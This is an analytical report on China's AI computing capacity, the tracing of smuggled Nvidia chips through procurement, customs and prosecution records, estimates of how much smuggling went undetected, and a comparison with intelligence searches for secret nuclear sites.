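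Reporters can visit Ulanqab. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA did so for *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) and had a very different experience from Bloomberg's in Yiwu. But local publicity often concerns planned capacity. The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab in August and called it the world's largest single AI computing facility, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Its 2 GW figure was the planned total, so the claim cannot be compared with the operating capacity of Colossus 2.

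### Official totals

Chinese officials publish national and regional computing totals, but these are hard to interpret unless they state the numerical precision used. A chip performs more operations per second when it works with less precise numbers. The H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and about one-thirtieth as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* puts China's total AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops (788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in June 2025, measured at 16 bits, or about 800,000 H100e. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) notes that the government's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops at 32 bits. Although this number is smaller, meeting it at 32 bits would take about 4.5 million H100s. The target covered all computing, including ordinary processors, so it is a poor guide to AI capacity.

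*Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua on People's Daily Online, reports that Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity had reached 363,000 petaflops (363 exaflops) by August 2026, but does not give the precision. If the figure is for 8-bit operations, it equals about 183,000 H100e, which is less than the 204,000 in Epoch's data for just two sites, Horinger and VNET's campus. If it is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 367,000 H100e. The 16-bit reading is more plausible, and would mean that Epoch has located a little over half of the region's computing capacity at those two sites. But the official total may also include non-AI machines or capacity that is not yet running.

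### Coverage in China

China has about 10% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch's sales data. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses a similar figure, 11%, which is based on Epoch's data on chip ownership but measured in gigawatts. Ten percent of a world total of 33 million H100e is 3.3 million. The three sites at Horinger, Ulanqab and Wuhu have 257,000 H100e between them, so they cover about 8% of China's estimated total.

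This figure is rough. If the world total is between 20 million and 50 million H100e, coverage in China is between 5% and 13%, before allowing for errors in the estimates for the three sites or China's share. Any smaller Chinese sites in Epoch's database would raise coverage slightly. Coverage in the United States is still much higher. Nearly all of the other 14.7 million H100e that Epoch has located is probably American, which would put US coverage at up to about 60%.

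Epoch's data includes few Chinese sites. Globaia attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify, but another reason is probably that Epoch began with American sites and has only recently extended its search. SemiAnalysis, which had a commercial reason to look, found over 1,000 Chinese facilities. A government with more analysts and better images could presumably measure many more sites than Epoch has.

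Anyone tracking China's AI computing would also have to look abroad, because satellite coverage of Chinese territory would miss the data centers that Chinese companies use elsewhere. Everlyn and colleagues expect the big Chinese technology companies to lease nearly 4 GW of data center capacity outside China by 2029, not counting the chips they rent from Western cloud companies. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a requirement for sellers to identify their customers.

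Chip supply currently gives a more reliable upper limit than satellite images on how much AI computing capacity China could hide at home. If every Ascend 910C that Huawei had sold by March 2026 were in one undeclared cluster, that cluster would have about 690,000 H100e, less than half the capacity of Colossus 2. But this estimate depends on outside estimates of Huawei's production, and it excludes Nvidia chips, including any smuggled ones.

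## How have smuggled AI chips been traced?

Investigators have traced smuggled AI chips mostly through documents, including Chinese tenders, customs records, sales contracts and the smugglers' own messages. Journalists and research groups exposed several of the best-known cases and prosecutors exposed the others, though the biggest allegations remain unproven. These cases often came to light more than a year after the first known shipment, whereas outsiders learn of most new data centers within a few months.

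### Procurement records

Chinese public bodies publish many of their tenders and contracts, some of which name the chips being bought. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that traces illicit trade, searched more than 100,000 of these documents with the *New York Times*. In August 2024 C4ADS reported that the search had identified 12 state-affiliated organisations buying restricted Nvidia chips after the export controls of October 2022. Some were already on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that companies need a licence to supply. Others were large universities and research labs.

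A later search of contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 found very few chips. C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, often listed among many other products in large orders. Its report, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), gives four examples, but only one is an awarded contract that names a restricted accelerator, in which a state telecommunications institute bought four Nvidia A100s. In another, Shanghai Maritime University had asked for two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the contract. The other two are for networking equipment and a facial recognition server.

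Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analysed more than 3,800 military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies. According to The Wire China, military units and academies requested specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of the requests were for A100s and A800s. Some requests may have been for chips that were legal at the time, because the period begins about three years before the controls. The records also do not show whether the restricted equipment reached the military.

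Tax invoices are stronger evidence because they record sales, not just intentions to buy. Bloomberg used Chinese tax records to find that Sharetronic, a company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 276 Supermicro and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million, or about $300,000 per server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. If each server had the usual eight accelerators, the invoices cover about 2,500 chips, more than 40 times as many as C4ADS found in six months of university and research contracts. The invoices did not show which chips were inside or who had supplied them, but every model the servers could have held was restricted.

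### Customs records

Customs records can show the route as well as the buyer. In the 2024 investigation, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that was importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips and had sent similar hardware to Beijing. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source research group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. One route, used in July and October 2024, ran through a Vietnamese firm called Etron to a company of the same name in Suzhou.

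The largest public search of this kind found 50 shipments that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS (2026) valued them at about $13.4 million, or $268,000 per shipment, roughly the price of one server with eight accelerators. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents. The count would miss any chips that smugglers described as something else.

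### Market reporting

Reselling restricted Nvidia chips is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise, and reporters can contact them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The next month the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. These counts show that a market existed, but they don't reliably measure its size because dealers have good reason to exaggerate their stock.

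In July 2025, the *Financial Times* had better evidence, drawn from dozens of sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the deals. It concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. The most widely available model was the B200, sold in ready-built racks of eight. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* put the price of a rack at up to $489,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 2,000 racks, or 16,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at about 24,000 chips, because it assumes nearly half were older models.

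Some chips could have been counted twice if dealers were selling to one another, but the contracts make the general scale believable. One seller, a company founded that February whose name translates as "Gate of the Era", reportedly accounted for almost $400 million.

Nvidia told the *Financial Times* that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The newspaper found no sign that Nvidia was involved in the sales or knew about them. That spring, Nvidia had dismissed Anthropic's warning about smuggling as "tall tales".

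The newspaper exposed the trade about two months after B200s became available in China in large quantities in mid-May. It could work that quickly largely because the dealers advertised so that customers could find them, which a government buying chips for its own undeclared cluster would not need to do.

### Megaspeed's missing chips

Comparing a company's imports with its inventory resembles the material accounting that nuclear inspectors do. The best-known attempt concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips housed mainly in Malaysia and Indonesia. Megaspeed began as a subsidiary of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It passed to a Singaporean shell company in November 2023 and became an official Nvidia cloud partner four days later, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). Business filings show that its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3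 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

The *New York Times* drew public attention to Megaspeed's purchases in October 2025, in an article that The New York Times headlined *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Bloomberg published a fuller count in December. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's staff had visited its sites and catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs. The subtraction is simple:

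136,000 imported − 86,000 catalogued = 50,000 not accounted for

At the average import price, 50,000 GPUs would be worth about $1.7 billion. If 80% of them were B200s, as Epoch AI assumes, they would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, slightly more computing power than a leading data center had in mid-2024.

The missing chips may have been in storage. Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China, but it would not say whether the stored chips accounted for the missing ones, according to *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's report. Most of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, had arrived more than six months earlier. That is a long time to leave such expensive equipment in storage, though data centers often open late.

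Timing could explain some of the gap too. The import total runs to November 2025 and includes a batch that arrived that month, so chips delivered after an inspector's visit would look missing. The two tallies may also have counted Megaspeed's GB200s differently, with one counting each as a single chip and the other counting it as two GPUs.

The published details are hard to reconcile. If more than half of the 136,000 GPUs were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models, so the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued must have included at least 18,000 Blackwells. Yet Nvidia's staff reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells at the data centers. The others may have been in warehouses, or "more than half" may refer to the value of the imports. Until someone explains the mismatch, the 50,000 figure is best treated as a rough discrepancy between two sets of records.

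Megaspeed denied any illegal shipments and said it complied with US export controls. Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that the chips were "where they are supposed to be", but a month later said only that it had identified "substantially" all of them. Bloomberg found no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China. Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese customers, including Alibaba, do not count as smuggling, because US rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent restricted chips outside China.

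The US government became suspicious long before the press did. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed on 16 November that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024, after detecting suspicious activity through its own monitoring. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials. Nvidia had therefore already decided not to supply Megaspeed when it gave public assurances about the company that autumn. The batch that arrived in November suggests that this decision did not stop all deliveries, perhaps because Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through other companies, as Tom's Hardware points out.

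The joint statement followed a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair, reportedly with a former Megaspeed executive. On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). A census that matched serial numbers to working chips could settle most of the question if Megaspeed let outsiders check it.

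On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*), along with six other companies, including one that Reuters identified as an Alibaba subsidiary. Alibaba said the subsidiary had never diverted restricted chips. The department's official reason for the listings was a "significant risk" of diversion (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*), and it did not state in the rule that any diversion took place. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and Singapore's police are conducting their own, but neither country appears to have charged Megaspeed.

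### The Supermicro indictment

Prosecutors can obtain private messages and security footage, which outsiders rarely see. The largest smuggling case became public on 19 March 2026, when federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed charges against three men, including Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro. Fortune (2026) reported that the indictment did not name Supermicro or its chief executive.

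The alleged scheme depended on a pass-through company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants directed Company-1 to order servers as if for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

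The $2.5 billion figure is the total of Company-1's purchases, though it is often given as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors valued only one set of diverted servers, at least $510 million worth shipped between late April and mid-May 2025. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, they also allege that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, which would imply more than $1.25 billion worth. Epoch estimates that the full $2.5 billion represents about 80,000 chips.

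The case also shows how an inspection can fail. Prosecutors say the men set out thousands of non-working replica servers to deceive Supermicro's compliance staff, including during an audit in August 2025. They allegedly reused some for a Commerce Department check, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December. Security cameras recorded one defendant and a broker preparing the replicas, using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers from one to another. Inspectors who only counted boxes and read labels might well have been satisfied, because they would have had to switch the servers on to be sure they worked.

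None of this has been proved. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty. One of the other men was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and there appear to be no reports of a verdict.

### Other prosecutions

The firmest evidence that smuggled chips reached China comes from the case of a company called Hao Global. Epoch AI lists 1,776 H100s that the company diverted and says, based on a plea deal, that they are believed to have reached China. That is about 2% of the number of chips Epoch attributes to the Supermicro case, but it is enough to show that some diversion has occurred.

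Prosecutors in Florida allege that two men used a fake property company to send 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which would have included 50 H200s and ten supercomputers containing H100s.

A supplier's compliance controls stopped another alleged scheme. According to charges that US authorities brought against three men in March 2026, an American businessman tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them with restricted chips, by pretending that the buyers were in Thailand. The court records include a message in which one of the men tells another, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." A second order for 500 servers also failed.

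Singapore's best-known case involves Dell and Supermicro servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia. It is a fraud case because Singapore does not enforce other states' export controls. In March 2025 the minister K. Shanmugam said the government did not know for certain whether the servers had gone on to another country (Fortune, 2025). In November 2026 AsiaOne reported that Singapore was still investigating four people charged with chip fraud, apparently in the same case.

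By then the US government had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to the joint statement on Megaspeed. Nvidia, which had earlier said only that there was no evidence, now told Gerut that its own due diligence had led to prosecutions, and that "unlawful diversion is a recipe for failure" because it does not service diverted systems. Lack of support may well deter buyers of very large clusters. It matters less to someone buying a few racks, and some of the Chinese dealers in the *Financial Times* investigation offered to test the equipment first.

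### How long exposure took

The table shows the time between the first known shipment or sale and public exposure, given as a range where a source reports only the year.

| Case | First known shipment or sale | Made public | Lag | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Chinese state-affiliated buyers | After October 2022 | August 2024 | Up to 22 months | *New York Times* and C4ADS |
| Etron shipments through Vietnam | July 2024 | May 2025 | 10 months | All Eyes on Wagner |
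| B200 racks on sale in China | Mid-May 2025 | July 2025 | About 2 months | *Financial Times* |
| Megaspeed (diversion not established) | 2023 | October 2025 | 21–31 months | *New York Times* |
| 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023 | September 2026 | 32–44 months | C4ADS |
| Supermicro servers (alleged) | 2024 | March 2026 | 15–27 months | US prosecutors |
| Florida property company (alleged) | October 2024 | By April 2026 | Up to 19 months | US prosecutors |

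Megaspeed's lag would be only about five months if measured from its biggest purchases. Bloomberg reportedly found that Megaspeed completed most of them in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, although the company's accounts already showed $3 billion of assets for 2024.

Customs data helped researchers in several of these cases, but none appears to have begun with a physical customs inspection. The lags end when the public found out, and governments sometimes knew earlier. Commerce was investigating Megaspeed at least nine months before the *New York Times* article. In the Supermicro case, it had put a hold on shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors unsealed the indictment, according to Epoch AI. But $510 million of servers allegedly left for China in a few weeks, so even an investigation of a few months could have been too late to stop them.

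### What satellites could add

Satellite images do not appear to have been decisive in any of these cases. A pallet of servers looks like any other cargo, and satellites cannot track one through a warehouse in Malaysia. They are more useful once the chips reach a data center. If Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs were 80% B200s and 20% H100s, running them would take about 84 MW of IT power. Analysts could check whether the company's known buildings had enough cooling for that many extra chips.

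Investigators could also use satellite images to examine any suspected destination. Megaspeed's 2024 investor presentation, written in Mandarin, mentioned a large computing cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding advertising jobs working on restricted Nvidia GPUs near a site in Shanghai. Images of the site might show how much power it could use, but could not establish whose chips were inside. If the missing chips were in a warehouse, they would need no cooling, so satellite images would show no sign of them.

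### Location checks on chips

A chip that could prove roughly where it was would make such counts much easier. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 km away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 km of it, so it cannot be in China. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make the signal travel faster. The chip would also need a secret key that its owner could not copy. Otherwise, another machine closer to the server could answer for it.

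Nvidia had developed optional location software by December 2025. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips, was before Congress in May 2026. None of the investigations described here appears to have used location checks, so their value in practice is still largely untested.

Location checks could have exposed the replica servers in the Supermicro case at once, because dummy servers cannot respond to them. At Megaspeed, they would have confirmed which chips were running in Southeast Asia and left a list of serial numbers for the rest. But a chip that doesn't respond may be in storage, broken, disconnected or in China, and the check would not show which. A government could keep smuggled chips offline in a secret data center. Other states would then learn that the chips were missing but not where they were. If the government had made the chips itself, other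 states would have no serial numbers to check unless an agreement required it to declare them.

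## How many smuggled chips were missed?

Known allegations of AI chip smuggling to China add up to about 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks the true total was probably about 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the allegations are all true, that interval means investigators and journalists had missed anywhere from almost none of the total to more than four-fifths of it.

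Analysts have to estimate the total number of smuggled chips because undetected ones can't be counted directly. They can divide the number of chips in known cases by the share of smuggling they think has been detected. Or they can estimate how many dealers sell smuggled chips and multiply by how many chips each one sells.

### The forecasts of 2023

Early estimates of the trade were very low. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* that hundreds of restricted chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China that year. The guess drew on a longer study, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), which gave a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000.

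The guess may well have been right. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a congressional committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but that industry sources had told him of large operations by early 2024.

The forecasts for later years look much too low. Grunewald and Aird thought smugglers aiming for large quantities could move about 5,500 chips in 2025, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Two later estimates for that year, 216,000 and 280,000, are both above the interval. The industry's growth explains part of the miss. Grunewald and Aird's upper figure was about 4% of the advanced chips they expected companies to make in 2025, while Epoch's total for smuggling is about 3% of the world's AI computing. As a share, smuggling was roughly within their range, though close to the top.

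### Counting dealers

By June 2025 the think tank's estimate was much higher. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 17,000 to 770,000.

Their model mainly covers small shell companies that supply dealers in China. It assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 dealers and 130 chips a month:

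75 dealers × 130 chips × 12 months = 117,000 chips a year

The low ends of both ranges give a total of about 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. The figure for sales per dealer is the weaker input. News reports suggested an average of about 200 chips a year per dealer, which would make the total only 15,000. Grunewald and Fist used that average as the bottom of their range because reporters had also described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. Most of the estimated 140,000 chips therefore come from large sellers, and nobody knows how many of those sellers there are.

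Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. Applying those averages to every listing gives a total stock of about 98,000 chips. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable, which weakens its apparent support for the model. Some listings may be fake, and stock on one date is not the same as a year's sales.

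The model also includes another kind of smuggling, in which real cloud companies in Southeast Asia buy chips in bulk and send some of them on to China. Grunewald and Fist gave this only about a 20% chance of being a major route in 2024. It now looks more important. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, both unproven, involve very large purchases by companies in the region and account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations.

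### From allegations to a total

Epoch AI's April 2026 model combines two estimates. The first, the diversion estimate, starts from the 282,000 H100e in known allegations. If all the allegations were true and covered a quarter of the smuggling, the total would be 282,000 ÷ 0.25, or 1.13 million H100e. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 530,000 H100e, because it discounts the allegations before dividing.

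Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips missing in the Megaspeed case did. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%. The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input. Doing the calculation once by hand, with the middle of each range, gives a rough estimate.

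| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro case: 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 | 56,000 |
| All other cases, at face value | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | about 191,000 |
| After the 80% accuracy discount | about 153,000 |

The next table divides both the full allegations and the discounted figure by different detection rates.

| Assumed detection rate | Total if every allegation is true | Total after the discounts |
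|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Raising the detection rate from 10% to 80% cuts the total by a factor of eight, far more than any of the discounts does. The last column runs from 190,000 to 1.5 million, almost the same as the 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million for Epoch's diversion estimate. At a 25% detection rate, the hand calculation is somewhat higher than Epoch's 530,000, probably because Epoch also has doubts about the smaller cases. Epoch's result implies that it counts about 133,000 H100e, a little under half of the alleged total.

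Epoch gives a range of 10–80% for the detection rate in its main text but 10–60% in a note. The model probably uses the narrower range, since 60% is as far above the median as 10% is below it on a logarithmic scale.

The total depends heavily on where Megaspeed's chips are. If the company's promised census found every chip outside China, the hand-calculated estimate at a 25% detection rate would fall from 610,000 to about 430,000. If all the missing chips turned out to be in China, the estimate would rise to 790,000.

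Dividing by a fixed detection rate raises the estimate with every new discovery, even if investigators have only become better at finding smuggled chips. If they discover a scheme that moved 10,000 H100e, the estimate rises by 40,000 unless the analyst also raises the detection rate. The true total has not changed, because the chips were already in China. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025, which comes from a similar simulation, rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment. Some increase was reasonable, because a case that big suggests the trade was larger than analysts had thought. But the indictment was also evidence that investigators were finding a larger share of it.

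### Where the detection rate comes from

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI assumed one, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers chip smuggling more like these crimes than like the drug trade. It argues that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

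The cases so far support that argument. Malaysian customs officers stopped 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported another seizure in October, of servers declared as electric components. In the Supermicro case alone, the servers to which prosecutors gave a specific value were worth about twenty times as much as both seizures combined.

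Even so, 25% may be too high. A tax office has a list of taxpayers and can audit them, whereas the Commerce Department had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald and Fist. Epoch also made its count four months after the end of 2025. Smuggling cases often take more than a year to become public, so some of the 2025 schemes that investigators will eventually find were probably still unknown.

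Other considerations suggest a higher detection rate. Nearly all the chips come from one company, whose partners keep sales records. A few huge schemes may also have moved most of the chips, and huge schemes are harder to hide. The share of chips detected could therefore be much higher than the share of schemes detected, so a rate borrowed from another crime could be very wrong if that rate counts cases.

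Investigators could estimate the share of smuggled chips that prosecutors missed by checking how many of the chips found by reporters came through schemes prosecutors knew about. The *Financial Times* documented about $1 billion of chip sales inside China in mid-2025 without relying on the prosecutors' case about the Supermicro scheme. If half of those chips had come through that scheme, prosecutors would have known about roughly half of that part of the market. Epoch AI notes that the newspaper mentioned Supermicro servers repeatedly but also Dell and Asus ones, and nobody has published the proportions or traced the servers to a particular scheme.

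Random inspections would be better still. CNAS proposed in 2023 that the US government register exported chips and ask owners to produce a random sample. If S is the number of registered chips and N is the number missing, the number of inspections needed for a probability p of picking at least one missing chip is:

inspections = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of 1 million registered chips were missing, 229 inspections would give a 90% chance of discovering at least one missing chip. If Epoch's central estimate of about 466,000 smuggled chips is right, about 50 inspections would probably be enough, even among 10 million registered chips. A few thousand would measure the missing share fairly precisely, replacing a borrowed rate with a measured one. Inspectors would have to check that each chip was genuine, because the Supermicro case involved replica servers, and some missing chips would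 be lost or broken rather than in China.

### The resale estimate

Epoch's other estimate, based on the Chinese market, is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch took the number of dealers in 2024 and the usual sales per dealer from Grunewald and Fist. For 2025 it widened the range to 20 to 200 dealers, because reporters had published fewer counts. It also allowed for much larger dealers between April and July, when the US government had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China and demand for smuggled chips was high.

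Epoch then adds chips that never pass through a dealer reporters could find. It assumes that such dealers handle 57–96% of the trade, with a median of 82%, which raises the total by only about a fifth. Epoch bases this assumption partly on the fact that every known diversion case involved middlemen. This is weak evidence, because a buyer who arranged everything privately would be the hardest to catch. A government filling an undeclared cluster would have good reason to buy that way, and the model could easily miss its purchases.

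Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion side. The result, 660,000, is nevertheless closer to the resale figure because both estimates have a small chance of being very large. For example, suppose two estimates each have an equal chance of being 1, 2 or 9, so both have a median of 2. The average of a random draw from each has a median of 5.

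Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges. The combined interval starts at 290,000, which is higher than the lower bound of either estimate. That would be justified if their errors were independent and tended to cancel out. If they share errors, the diversion estimate's 180,000 is a more cautious lower bound.

### How much the estimates agree

The three main estimates look fairly similar. The table gives medians with 90% intervals.

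| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | Total in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 (17,000–770,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the figure above | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The three estimates share data and sources, however. ChinaTalk adopted Grunewald and Fist's number for 2024 and added its own for 2025. Epoch reused Grunewald and Fist's dealer counts and sales ranges, and thanks them and ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria for feedback. All three also rely on the same few newspaper investigations. If the reporters who found about 70 dealers in 2024 missed most of the market, all three estimates would be too low, and they would be too high if many of those dealers had nothing to sell.

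Epoch's diversion estimate is more independent because it starts from shipments and indictments rather than dealers. But its list includes several brokers whom reporters interviewed in China, and some of the *Financial Times* chips may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The agreement between 530,000 and 700,000 is mildly reassuring at best, because both ranges are wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

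ChinaTalk and Epoch differ mainly in how powerful they think the chips were. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each more powerful than two H100s. The *Financial Times* reporting and the Supermicro indictment both support the view that Blackwells made up a large share. ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is probably a little high, because it treats all 140,000 chips as H100s, while Grunewald and Fist's total also included the much slower A100.

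ChinaTalk also estimated China's total computing by working out how much Chinese AI companies would need for their models. The result, about 2.8 million H100e, nearly matched the total from counting chips. The match is weak evidence about smuggling. The total includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and its 90% interval runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, so adding or removing 200,000 smuggled H100e would make no noticeable difference.

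### Evidence since April 2026

No detailed public critique of Epoch AI's model appears to exist, and Epoch does not seem to have revised its estimate. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Epoch had left smuggled chips out of China's total, while judging that they were unlikely to number in the millions. It used the new estimate to add them on 30 April, the day after publishing it.

The most important new evidence came in September, when Juniewicz, who also wrote the April report, published *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. It compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers would produce a gap like this if they mislabelled servers leaving Malaysia but declared them on arrival in China.

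At the average price and mix of chips that Epoch assumes for the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would amount to about 100,000 chips, with the computing power of 180,000 H100s. This one route would then account for as much computing power as the low end of Epoch's estimate for all diverted chips. The 50 shipments that C4ADS traced were worth only 0.4% of the missing $3.2 billion.

The gap does not prove smuggling on that scale, because two countries' trade records seldom match. Malaysia may record servers sent through Hong Kong or Singapore as exports to those places, while China records the same servers as coming from Malaysia. Some of the servers may also have contained no restricted chips. Even if all of them were smuggled, many could be the same servers that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case, so analysts should not add the 180,000 to the existing total. The trade data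 makes the lowest estimates less likely but does little to rule out the highest.

### What the lower bound implies

Epoch's lower bound of 290,000 H100e is more than three times its estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger, and the more cautious bound of 180,000 is more than twice that estimate. These chips were smuggled even though the US government controlled their supply and could subpoena the sellers, blacklist the buyers and prosecute people in its own courts. But the Commerce Department's entire budget for enforcing export controls was only $55 million in 2024, according to Grunewald and Fist, so a better-funded effort might have stopped more.

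If smuggled chips totaled 290,000 H100e and the allegations are accurate, outsiders and investigators eventually learned about almost all of them, but mostly after the chips had gone. If the total was 660,000 H100e, more than half went to buyers whom no public case has identified.

Most of these chips are probably scattered among many companies, and Bloomberg's reporters found no evidence that they had gone to centralised sites. But to build an undeclared cluster of 100,000 H100e, a government would need only about a third of the smuggled computing power at Epoch's lower bound, or 15% at its central estimate.

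## When states and outside analysts looked for the same secret nuclear site, who found it first?

At four of the best-known secret nuclear sites, intelligence services suspected what was going on about six months to eight years before the public did. Nuclear weapons programs are the best comparison for a search for undeclared AI clusters, because governments and outsiders have looked for the same hidden buildings and enough is now public to compare their results.

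The last column of the table gives the time between an intelligence service suspecting that a site had a nuclear purpose and the public learning where it was.

| Site | Building began | Intelligence services | Public | States' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | Suspected enrichment by late 2001 | August 2002 | About 8 months |
| Fordow, Iran | 2002–2004, resumed 2006 | Watched the tunnels for years, saw telling construction in early 2009 | September 2009 | 6–9 months |
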